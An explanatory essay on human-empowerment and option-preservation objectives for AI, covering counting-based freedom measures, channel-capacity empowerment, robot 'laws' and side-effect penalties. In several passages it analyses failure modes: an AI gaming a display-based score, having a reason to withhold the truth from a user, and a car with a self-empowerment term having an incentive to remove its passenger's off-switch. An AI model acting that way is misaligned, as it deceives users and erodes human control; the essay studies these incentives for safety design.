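# Human empowerment and the preservation of options as formal objectives for AI

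## Why give an AI the aim of keeping people's options open, and how options are counted

An AI with the formal objective of human empowerment aims to protect or enlarge what people are able to bring about. It considers many things a person might want and estimates how well they could get each from their present situation. It then acts to widen this range, or at least keep it from shrinking, rather than trying to work out what the person wants and deliver it. Researchers have formalised this idea in several ways. Some measure a person's control over later events as the capacity of a communication channel, some penalise an AI for closing off possibilities, some train assistants to raise a user's empowerment score, and some start from axioms about human power. All of them need a way to count a person's options and value them. Economists and philosophers worked on that problem long before anyone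 applied it to AI, and their results explain much of what the newer measures get right and wrong.

The reason to give an AI the aim of keeping people's options open is that its guesses about what they want may be wrong. Suppose a driverless car can take its passenger to one of four destinations: home, work, the clinic or the coast. A passenger who has asked for work every weekday for a year might love the job, only need the wage, or not know that the car goes to the coast. If the car's software inferred from this record that the passenger wants to be at work and started driving there unprompted, the inference could be wrong. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue for leaving inferred goals out altogether because people's goals change, observers cannot reliably identify them, and predictions of them stay uncertain. They want a goal-agnostic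 objective, meaning an aim that does not depend on knowing or guessing what the person wants. Their AI still needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and a model of which actions lead to which results. They call it a "working hypothesis" that a goal-agnostic aim is enough to make an AI both safe and useful.

The main alternative still has the AI infer what the person wants, but tries to make that inference safe. In an assistance game, a framework introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, the AI and the person share one reward function (a score for how good each outcome is), but only the person knows it, and the AI learns about it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a true reward function to exist and to be identifiable. If an assistance-game car estimates an 80% chance that its passenger wants to go to work and a 20%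 chance that they want to go to the clinic, it will ask if asking takes little effort, and will otherwise probably drive to work. A goal-agnostic car doesn't estimate these chances. It takes a road from which both places are still reachable and waits for the passenger to choose. The drawback is that it has little basis for doing the passenger a favour unasked, since it has no view about which favours they would like.

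### States, actions, policies and value

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of sequential decision-making. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the car standing at a certain corner with half its battery left and the passenger aboard. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as the passenger saying "clinic" or the car turning left. The current state and the agents' actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. For example, a request for the clinic might get the passenger there in three steps with probability 0.95 and otherwise leave the car behind roadworks. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "on weekday mornings, say 'work' with probability 0.9 and 'clinic' with probability 0.1".

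Discounting multiplies a reward by a number γ below 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 now. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward an agent can expect from that state on if it follows the policy. If the passenger's only reward is 1 for reaching the clinic, the value of the street corner is 0.95 × 0.729, or about 0.69, for a passenger who says "clinic" and 0 for one who says "coast".

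Goal-agnostic measures drop the single fixed reward but keep nearly everything else. In Heitzig and Potham's model, neither the people nor the AI receives any external reward. A goal is a set of states in which the person would count it as achieved, and the AI considers many such goals at once.

### Counting the menu

If every request is certain to succeed, the obvious measure of the passenger's options is their number. Researchers usually put this number on a logarithmic scale, in bits, so that being able to bring about any one of k outcomes for certain counts as log₂ k bits. Two destinations are 1 bit, four are 2 bits, and a single destination is 0 bits because it leaves the passenger no choice. The logarithm makes separate choices add up. If the passenger can pick one of four destinations and one of eight radio stations, there are 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = 5 bits, which is 2 for the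 destination plus 3 for the station. The logarithm also gives more weight to losing an option when few remain. Going from two destinations to one loses 1 bit, while going from 1,024 to 1,023 loses about 0.0014. Heitzig and Potham's measure also comes to log₂ k when a person can attain any one of k goals for certain.

Bits can measure what a person does as well as what they could do. In *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, as a measure of freedom. If a passenger goes home on half of their trips, to work on a quarter, and to the clinic and the coast on an eighth each, the entropy of their trips is 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits only if all four destinations were equally common. A passenger who always goes to work has an entropy of 0, even if the other three destinations are available, so a measure of the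 options people use can differ greatly from a measure of the options they have.

Taking a logarithm never changes which of two menus comes out ahead. Whether bits measure freedom therefore depends on whether counting does, and here there is a theorem. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave simple counting as the only way to rank menus by the freedom they offer. A menu here is a set of options from which the person will pick one. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states the axioms roughly like this:

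- Anonymity: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. A car that only goes home and a car that only goes to the coast are equal, because neither passenger has a choice.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: if the same new option joins two menus, or the same option leaves both, the ranking of the two menus stays as it was.

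The car example shows how to prove that the ranking depends only on the number of destinations. By anonymity, {home} ties with {clinic}, and adding work to both gives a tie between {home, work} and {clinic, work}. Anonymity also makes {work} tie with {coast}, and adding the clinic to both gives a tie between {clinic, work} and {clinic, coast}. So {home, work} ties with {clinic, coast}, and the same steps work for any two menus of equal size. For menus of unequal size, {home, work} beats {home}, and adding the clinic to both shows that the three-option menu beats a two-option one.

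Foster weakened the axioms in turn and concluded that it is mainly anonymity, which treats options as interchangeable, that leads to counting. If the axioms require only that a second option never reduce freedom, they allow counting and one other ranking, a useless one in which all menus tie. If independence also covers only adding options and not removing them, the result is counting up to some cap, so that, for example, every menu of three or more destinations ties. Options remain interchangeable in both cases. Foster reads the theorem as describing what can be done with very little information, since someone who cannot tell the options apart can do little except count them. Someone who knows the person's preferences needs to explain why they are ignoring them.

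Designers of a goal-agnostic AI choose to ignore evidence about people's preferences. To justify this, they have to argue that the evidence is too unreliable to use or too dangerous to act on. That may well be right for a very powerful system, but ignoring preferences means they have to deal with the problems of counting options.

### Near-duplicates, worthless options and capabilities

One of those problems is that near-duplicates count as separate options. If the car offers home, work, the clinic and each of 61 parking bays at the coast, the passenger has 64 destinations, or 6 bits, three times the original score. If home, work and the clinic are then removed, the passenger can go only to the coast but still has log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits.

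The natural repair is to count only options that differ enough. Foster mentions a 1993 proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to consider the options' characteristics, or their dissimilarity, instead of their number. Pattanaik and Xu themselves defined a ranking based on similarity in 2000, and Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that three conditions characterise it uniquely. One is the old assumption that all one-option menus tie. Someone must also decide what counts as similar, and the answer depends on the person. Most passengers would count the coast as one option, but a passenger who has arranged to meet a friend in bay 14 would count at least two. In an AI, this decision is built into how the state is described. Software that records position to the nearest metre counts many options along the coast, while software that records the name of the town counts one.

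The other standing objection is that the score counts worthless options. Adding a disused quarry to the original four destinations raises the score from 2 bits to 2.32, though nobody will ever ask to go there. Economists already have a way to avoid this, which is to score a set of options by the one the person most prefers. The quarry then adds nothing, but neither does any other destination except the favourite, so for a passenger who likes the clinic best, a car that goes only to the clinic would score the same as one that goes everywhere. This method also relies on the person's preferences, which a goal-agnostic aim was meant to do without.

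Foster describes a middle way, in which the person has several possible preferences and one menu beats another only if it does at least as well under all of them and better under some. Suppose the passenger will want either home most or the clinic most, and the quarry least in both cases. Then {home, clinic} beats {home, quarry}, and adding the quarry to {home, clinic} changes nothing. With only one possible preference, this is the best-item rule. With every conceivable preference included, each option is the favourite under some preference, so one menu beats another only if it contains everything on the other menu and more. Foster adds that if one follows Kenneth Arrow in assigning probabilities to the preferences, and treats them all as equally likely, the ranking can reduce to counting again. These rules range from assuming full knowledge of a person's goals to assuming none, and the two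 objections are strongest at the no-knowledge end, where goal-agnostic objectives fall. Moving away from that end requires some beliefs about what people want.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen openly builds judgements about value into his capability approach. He defines a person's capabilities as the real freedoms they have to achieve "beings and doings they value and have reason to value", as Foster summarises it. Options that nobody has reason to value therefore don't count, and neither do options a person can't use, such as a stop without a ramp for a passenger in a wheelchair. Capabilities also have several dimensions, such as nutrition, knowledge and friendship, so more of one need not make up for less of another. Foster calls measurement the main challenge, understandably, since someone has to decide which doings people have reason to value. Heitzig and Potham take their inspiration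 from Sen but use a wide range of possible goals instead of a list of fundamental capabilities, which they consider difficult to draw up and too demanding of the AI's understanding.

### What an unused option is worth

None of this explains why a person should care about an option they end up not taking. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the classic answer. He studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, who never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He proved that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu is then a sum, over the tastes the person might turn out to have, of the value of the best item under each taste:

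V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), where x ranges over the options on menu A and s over the possible tastes.

Suppose the passenger is equally likely to wake up well or ill tomorrow. The coast is worth 10 to the passenger if well and 0 if ill, the clinic is worth 0 if well and 10 if ill, and home is worth 4 either way. A car that goes only to the coast or only to the clinic is worth 5 on average, while a car that goes to both is worth 10. Adding home raises the value of the coast-only car from 5 to 7, but adds nothing to the car that already goes to both the coast and the clinic. An option's worth therefore depends on what else is available, which a plain count of options cannot show.

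Kreps's result also narrows the difference between the two kinds of car, because an assistance-game AI that is unsure what the passenger will want has a reason to keep several destinations reachable. That reason weakens as the AI grows more confident, and the passenger loses the options even if the confidence is misplaced. A goal-agnostic AI keeps them open however much it observes.

Some options cannot be recovered once they are lost. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what this implies for developing wild land, and economists call the extra value they found in waiting to learn more "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a book on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, explains it with a forest that its owner can clear for farming now, or keep and decide about later. Suppose, with invented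 numbers, that farming earns a certain 60 now and 60 later, 120 in all. The standing forest gives 20 now and later turns out to be worth either 160 or 0, with equal chances, so keeping it for good is worth 20 + 80 = 100 on average, less than clearing it. But an owner who waits will learn the forest's value before deciding, and can keep it if it is worth 160 or farm the land for 60 if it is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 20 + 80 + 30 = 130 on average, 10 more than clearing now.

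Delay brings this gain only when there is uncertainty, the step cannot be undone, and there is a chance to learn more before taking it. In the original argument, as Hanemann (1985) restates it in *Quasi-Option Value*, the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody will ever learn anything more. The effect is not always large. The chapter reports a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Delay can also remove options. Delaying action on global warming avoids spending money that could not be recovered, but meanwhile the warming may become irreversible. Similarly, if a car keeps every road open until noon, its passenger misses a ten o'clock appointment at the clinic.

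For Arrow and Fisher, keeping an option is a means to choosing well later, and the owner does eventually choose. An objective that rewards only the number of open options includes no point at which to choose. Their argument also depends on the same owner learning and deciding. If somebody else can sell the forest in the meantime, the owner cannot count on the 130.

### Four questions about the car

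In the earlier example, the car had four certain destinations, which gave the passenger 2 bits. If the car responds to "coast" by driving home, the passenger can still make four requests and the dashboard still lists four places, but only three outcomes are possible, so the passenger has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Any sensible measure of options has to count possible outcomes rather than listed choices.

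Counting outcomes is only a start, because the value of a menu also depends on how the choice is made and what the person choosing cares about. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) shows this with two options. Suppose the clinic is better than the coast, and the coast is added to a menu that has only the clinic. If a random device picks, the addition makes the menu worse. If the passenger picks and cares only about the result, it makes no difference. If the passenger values having a choice, or might change their mind, it makes the menu better. Foster describes a case in which a mortal enemy picks from the menu, so adding options can never help and may hurt.

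With an AI between the person and the outcome, these cases stop being curiosities. They lead to four questions that one can put to any measure of human options:

1. Do the options matter to the person? Parking bays and quarries raise a count without giving the passenger anything.
2. Does choosing a thing produce that thing? Imagine a car that takes "home" to mean work, "work" to mean the clinic, "clinic" to mean the coast and "coast" to mean home. Four requests still lead to four different places, which is 2 bits, and a passenger who does not know the code never arrives where they asked to go. Foster cites an objection by Walter Bossert that bears on this: Pattanaik and Xu presume that people completely control what they get.
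3. Can the options be withdrawn? One passenger owns a car that nobody else can alter. Another rides in a car whose operator can delete the clinic overnight. Today they both have 2 bits. Foster's own example is Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher after her society has struck civil engineering, the job she preferred, off her list as unsuitable for women.
4. Is the person still doing the choosing? In other versions of Jill's story a village chieftain leans on her until she goes along with his preferences, or a government functionary makes the choice for her. The job may be the same one she would have picked freely. Suppes holds that actions fully under someone else's control are not free actions, and a car that can talk its passenger into any of four destinations leaves all four on the menu.

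## Empowerment: control measured as the capacity of a channel

Counting the places a passenger can reach works only when each request has one certain result. If the car responds to "coast" by driving to the coast half the time and home the other half, it is unclear whether the coast should count as reachable. Empowerment, the oldest of the formal measures, handles such cases with information theory. It treats the passenger's request as a message sent through a noisy channel, and the place where the car ends up as the message received. It measures the passenger's control as the channel's capacity, which is the most information the channel can carry.

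### Mutual information and capacity

Suppose the passenger makes the four requests equally often and the car honours them all. An observer who knows this, but has not heard today's request, has 2 bits of uncertainty about where the car will go. Hearing the request removes all of it. Mutual information is this drop in uncertainty:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action (the request), S is the resulting state (the destination), H(S) is the entropy of the destination, and H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains once the request is known. For the obedient car, the difference is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. For a car that picks a destination at random, whatever the passenger says, it is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. H(S) alone does not distinguish the two cars, because it is 2 bits for both.

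Mutual information depends on what the passenger happens to ask for. It is 1.75 bits for the uneven mix of trips in the earlier entropy example and 0 for a passenger who always asks for work, although the car would have obeyed any other request. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution of requests could produce:

C = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) of the requests.

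Capacity therefore depends on the car and its roads, not on the passenger's habits. The information a person's actual actions carry, which later sections call effective empowerment, can be far lower than the capacity.

Capacity, unlike mutual information, also requires a causal link. Suppose the car follows a timetable that sends it home and to the clinic equally often, and the passenger, who has read the timetable, always asks for the next stop. Requests and destinations match perfectly in the trip records, which gives 1 bit of mutual information, but the passenger controls nothing. For this reason *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), defines the channel by intervention, meaning that someone sets the action independently of everything else and sees what follows. Under this definition, the channel from requests to destinations has a capacity of 0. An AI that estimated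 people's control from logs alone could wrongly conclude that this passenger controls the car.

The capacities of five cars show how the measure treats unreliable service.

| What the car does with requests | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| Honours all four | 2 |
| Honours three, and drives home when asked for the coast | 1.58 |
| Honours three, and honours "coast" half the time, otherwise driving home | 1.70 |
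| Honours each request with probability 0.9, otherwise goes to one of the other three places at random | 1.37 |
| Ignores requests | 0 |

The second row matches the earlier count of three possible outcomes. If the car instead refused by staying at the kerb, and the passenger had no other way to make it stay there, the car would still score 2 bits, because staying put is also an outcome. A refusal lowers the score only when it merges two outcomes that used to be distinct.

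In the third row, the mutual information is 1.66 bits if the passenger makes all four requests equally often, which is below the maximum. Asking for the coast less often raises it, because that request has the least predictable result. The best frequencies are 4/13 each for work and the clinic, 3/13 for home and 2/13 for the coast. The standard way to find such frequencies is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with all actions equally likely and computes how much each action's results differ from the average result. It then raises the probability of the actions with more distinctive results and repeats until the mutual information stops changing.

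The fourth car scores lower than the second, although the fourth will usually go anywhere and the second never goes to the coast. A patient who must not miss an appointment at the clinic might agree with that ranking, but someone who lives at the coast would not. The ranking is the same for both people because the formula for capacity doesn't include anyone's goals.

### The 2005 definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, turned channel capacity into a general measure of an agent's control. They were looking for a single quantity that could stand in for the many things organisms seem to pursue, such as sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees or money in a bank account. What these have in common, they argued, is that having more of them lets the agent do more. They defined n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to what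 the agent's sensor reads n steps later:

E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all probability distributions of the action sequences.

If every action sequence has one certain result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. If nothing the agent does changes the reading, empowerment is 0. The resulting advice, in their words, is "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

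An agent that maximises empowerment scores the states its possible next actions lead to and moves to the one with the highest score. It uses the distribution that achieves the maximum only to compute these scores, not to choose its actions. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with an agent near a cliff. The agent may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option, but it won't jump if it expects the fall to leave it unable to act. If its footing is unreliable, it also keeps back from the edge.

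The 2005 definition fixes the whole action sequence in advance, so it undervalues the ability to look and react. Suppose the dashboard has two buttons, one for home and one for the clinic, which swap sides at random each time the car starts. A passenger who commits to either side beforehand is equally likely to end up at either place, so empowerment is 0 bits, but a passenger who looks first can always reach the chosen place, so it is 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a "closed-loop" form that gives 1 bit in this case. It lets each action depend on everything the person has seen so far and scores the whole path instead of only its end.

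Their version also makes explicit that a person who shares the world with a robot has a channel that runs partly through the robot. For each thing the person might do, they average the results over the robot's own policy π:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the person's action and b the robot's.

The passenger has 2 bits of empowerment because the car's policy is to obey. If the car always drove home instead, the same passenger on the same roads would have 0 bits.

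### How far ahead to look

The number of steps, n, is the main setting a designer has to choose. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), computes empowerment for an agent on an unlimited square grid that can move one cell in four directions or stay put. The agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five, wherever it starts. The paper then places the agent in a walled maze of 100 cells. With one step, an agent in the middle of a small room scores the same as one in an open field. With five steps, scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 (46 cells), and the cells with high scores are roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covers only nearby cells.

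That only works if the agent's surroundings resemble what lies beyond the horizon. Salge and colleagues report a similar experiment with a box the agent could push, in which the link between empowerment and overall position disappeared once the box was too far for the agent to reach. In the car, empowerment computed over a ten-minute horizon doesn't show that the last charging point is about to fall out of range.

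Very long horizons cause a different problem. Within 100 steps the maze agent could reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and it would have no reason to prefer any cell. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out for them. Similarly, if the horizon is a whole day, a passenger stranded an hour from the clinic has as much empowerment as one who lives next door to it. Their empowerment differs only if something, such as a flat battery, cannot be undone within the day.

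The computation required also grows with the horizon. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and 9,765,625 for ten, although on the open grid the ten-step sequences end in only 221 different cells. If the results are certain, a program can count the end states. With noise it needs the probability of every result of every sequence, which soon becomes infeasible, so researchers use approximations. One method keeps only the short sequences that contribute most to the score, extends each by a few steps, and repeats. Another tries a random sample of sequences, which works when results are certain and the possible end states aren't too spread out.

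Positions and speeds that vary continuously need a different approach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's actions as small pushes on the path the system would follow by itself, and keeps only the part of the response that is proportional to the push. It limits the total strength of the pushes and adds noise to the sensor, since a perfectly precise sensor could distinguish infinitely many results. The result is a textbook channel, and a standard method can find its capacity quickly by giving more of the available strength to the directions in which pushes have the clearest effect. Because the method considers only small pushes, the score describes small deviations from the present course and may miss options that require a large one.

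### What the agent sees and what it changes

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately measured control at the agent's own sensors, counting only the differences the agent itself perceives, so that they didn't have to choose an outside viewpoint. Whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right depends on what one looks at, and a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, though the patient will never know it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls the sensor-based version observation empowerment. The same calculation with the state of the world as its endpoint gives state empowerment.

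The two can differ a great deal, as the companion paper's experiment with a box shows. An agent on the open grid could push a box that occupied one cell. When its sensor reported only its own position, its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. When the sensor also reported the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 distinguishable results instead of 61, although the agent could move the box equally well in both cases. When the box could not be moved, empowerment stayed between 5.86 and 5.93 bits whether or not the agent could see it.

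It may be harmless or even sensible for an agent choosing its own actions to ignore effects it can't perceive. But an AI that maximises a person's observation empowerment can raise the score by changing what the person sees, which is often easier than changing what they can do. Suppose the car always drives home but offers a dashboard with 16 colour themes. If the passenger's sensor is the dashboard, they have 4 bits of control over it and 0 bits over where they go. Adding another 16 themes raises the score to 5 bits, but the passenger still can't get to the clinic.

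Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, which he describes as a working draft, proves how far the two measures can come apart. Let V be the part of the world's state that matters and D the display through which someone observes it. Then:

- state empowerment exceeds observation empowerment by at most the largest possible H(V | D), which is the uncertainty about the world left to someone who can read the display;
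- observation empowerment exceeds state empowerment by at most the largest possible H(D | V), which is the uncertainty about the display left to someone who knows the state.

The proof splits the information that actions carry about V and D together in two ways, once starting with V and once starting with D. In the car with the themes, knowing the destination leaves 4 bits of uncertainty about the display, and observation empowerment is 4 bits higher than empowerment over the world. With a dashboard that only ever shows "trip completed", observation empowerment is too low instead. The display leaves up to 2 bits of uncertainty about the destination, so a passenger who can reach all four places has 2 bits of empowerment over the world and 0 over the display.

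Agreement between the two scores today does not make one a safe substitute for the other. Csaky proves that maximising the wrong score loses, on the right one, at most the amount by which the gap between them varies across all available choices. Suppose the car can either obey requests and show the destination, worth 2 bits on both scores, or drive home regardless of the request and offer the 16 themes, worth 4 bits on the display and 0 in the world. The scores agree on the first choice, but an AI that maximises control over the display picks the second, and the passenger loses all 2 bits of control over the world.

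He also built small artificial worlds in which this can be calculated exactly. In one, the task depends on 4 hidden bits, and the agent can also set an irrelevant 8-bit variable. An agent that maximises plain empowerment spends its effort on the irrelevant variable, learns nothing about the hidden bits, and succeeds at the task 6.2% of the time, the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. Poor search cannot explain the failure, because the agent found the true maximum of its objective. He tested no trained systems and designed the worlds to bring out this failure, so the result gives little evidence of how often real systems would fail this way.

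Measuring control over the world's state removes the dashboard problem only if someone has decided what belongs to that state. A car that drives home whatever the request, but logs each one, has 2 bits of state empowerment if the state includes the log. Shah and colleagues make this decision explicit with a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state an agent is trying to control. Csaky's remedy also requires someone to specify which distinctions matter, a step he calls a normative part of designing the task. The problem extends beyond displays and logs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising capacity can favour control over things that are irrelevant to all of a person's possible goals.

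A person's beliefs about what they can do may differ from both scores. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, computed from how the world actually responds, from subjective empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs about how it responds. If the car drives home when asked for "coast" and the passenger doesn't know this, their objective empowerment is 1.58 bits and their subjective empowerment is 2 bits. Telling them the truth would lower the subjective score, so an AI that maximised it would have a reason not to tell them. But the objective score is also flawed, because it gives full credit for a destination the passenger has never heard of.

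### Three scores for one robot

Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a basis for how robots should behave around people. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm, require it to obey people unless that would cause harm, and require it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Robots struggle to apply such rules because words like "harm" are ambiguous and hard to connect to sensor data. Salge and Polani suggested replacing the laws with three capacities. They presented these as guidelines for a robot that also has a main job, and did not claim they were a complete ethics.

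**Human empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to that person's sensors, and the robot chooses its own actions to raise it. This is the counterpart of the law against harm, since an injured or trapped person can do less. In one simulation, a laser barrier blocked a person's way but could not damage the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam so they could pass, but this only made a difference when the person was close enough to the barrier to use the gap. Their empowerment dropped when the robot stood right next to them, because it was in their way.

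**Robot empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from the robot's actions to its own sensors, and it replaces the law of self-preservation. A broken or stuck robot has an empowerment near zero, so the robot avoids such states without needing a list of them. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot, built by other researchers, that followed a person while acting to keep its own empowerment high. It stayed clear of walls and avoided a narrow passage. Its programmers had coded it by hand to follow the person, and its model did not include what the person might do.

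**Human-to-robot transfer empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It is meant to keep the robot within the person's influence, and stands in for the law of obedience. Neither of the other scores gives a robot a reason to stay around when it has nothing to contribute. In a simulation where the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, transfer empowerment was high where the robot had a clear line of sight to the person. A robot can score well without doing what the person means, as long as it responds consistently enough for the person to learn which gesture produces which response. A robot that always moves in the opposite direction scores as well as one that copies.

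Most of the evidence about combining the scores comes from a dungeon game in which Guckelsberger, Salge and a colleague had a computer-controlled companion maximise a weighted sum of such capacities, looking two steps ahead. When two enemies threatened both characters, the companion moved out of danger, rescued the player, and then dealt with the remaining threat, a sequence nobody had programmed. The companion's own empowerment also kept it out of narrow corridors, so it lost the player there until the researchers added a transfer term, which ran from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. Salge and Polani generally prefer the opposite direction, because rewarding a robot for its influence over a person gives it an incentive to take control away from that person.

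The terms conflict most directly over who controls the robot. In another simulation, the robot shut down whenever the person came within a set distance. Transfer empowerment was highest around that distance, because the person could stop the robot by stepping forward, and the robot's own empowerment started to fall in the same area. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one party has all of it, the other has none. Asimov dealt with such conflicts by ranking his laws, whereas a weighted sum lets the robot trade one score against another.

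For example, suppose the car can go to four places by itself, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment, and a switch would let the passenger keep it at the kerb for the whole horizon. If the car expects the passenger to press the switch with probability q, its own empowerment falls to 2(1 − q) bits, while the passenger gains 1 bit of influence over it. If these two terms have equal weight, the car scores higher without the switch whenever q is above one half, so it has an incentive to remove the switch when the passenger is most likely to use it. Including the passenger's own empowerment with the same weight adds another bit in favour of the switch, so keeping it is never worse. Whether the car accepts the switch therefore depends on the weights, which the definition of empowerment does not fix.

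A robot that protects its own empowerment also has a reason to avoid people it can't predict. The dungeon companion kept out of the player's line of fire because its model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it. The researchers fixed this by having it assume that the player would not choose to kill it. Shah and colleagues found a problem that was harder to fix when they simulated two pendulums joined by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. Pendulums of similar strength cooperated, but when one was stronger it came to dominate the other. Neither pendulum's objective included the other's empowerment, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a robot whose objective includes the person's. But it suggests that the weight on the robot's own empowerment matters more as the robot grows stronger.

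The human term has problems even without a conflict. To compute it, the robot has to know what the person can do and perceive, and uncertainty about either lowers its estimate just as real unpredictability in the world does. The robot could therefore raise its estimate of someone's empowerment just by learning more about them. The term also covers only the next few steps. Salge and Polani expect a robot using it to stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but they point out that people also accept limits on what they can do now, such as environmental laws, to avoid losing more later. The robot would count those limits only as a loss.

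## Penalties for closing off options: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

An AI that maximises someone's empowerment always has a reason to add options. Another family of methods gives the AI an ordinary task and reduces its reward whenever it closes off options. Researchers devised these methods to prevent side effects, meaning damage an agent does because its reward leaves out the thing it damages. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot breaks it to save a second. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might then knock over a lamp, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

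*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed discouraging large effects in general, and noted that this requires a baseline to compare them with. A ban on irreversible changes would go too far. As Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out, a robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward:

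r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here d measures how far the state after the action deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight on that deviation. Walking through the vase saves little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain. Making the omelette earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. Researchers call such a penalty an impact measure, and its designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation.

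### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as the highest value of γᴺ the agent can expect, where N is the number of steps it takes to get there:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], over all the agent's policies.

A state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the probability of getting there at all.

Earlier methods protected a single state, usually the starting one, and gave the agent a penalty of 1 − R, where R is the reachability of that state. An agent that broke one vase had already made the starting state unreachable and received the maximum penalty, so it could break ninety-nine more without being penalized further. The same fault appears in the Box gridworld, a small artificial world of square cells. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it right, where it can still be moved, or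 down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner.

Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states S:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

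Pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, so it now receives a larger penalty. Unlike a penalty on lost empowerment, relative reachability penalizes the loss of a state regardless of which others become reachable. If the driverless car stopped going to the coast and started going to the quarry, the passenger's empowerment would stay at 2 bits. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent destroys one object and supplies another, and a penalty on lost empowerment might be zero.

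A grid of six cells is small enough to work through by hand:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | start | vase | goal |
| Bottom | empty | empty | empty |

The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and it breaks the vase if it enters the vase's cell. The straight route through that cell takes two steps, and the detour along the bottom takes four. A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. From the start, the agent can reach all 11 states, five with the vase whole and six with it broken. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the latter six. With γ = 1 and standing still as the baseline, the penalty is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, for the first step of the straight route and zero for the first step of the detour.

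### Three baselines and what they encourage

The **starting-state baseline** compares the world with how it was when the agent began. It works if nothing but the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Once the sushi is eaten, every state containing it is unreachable, so agents with the relative reachability penalty took it off the belt before the customer got it. The cruder penalty on unreachability passed this test, but only because the moving belt had already made the starting state unreachable. The agent received the maximum penalty whatever it did, so the penalty didn't influence its choices.

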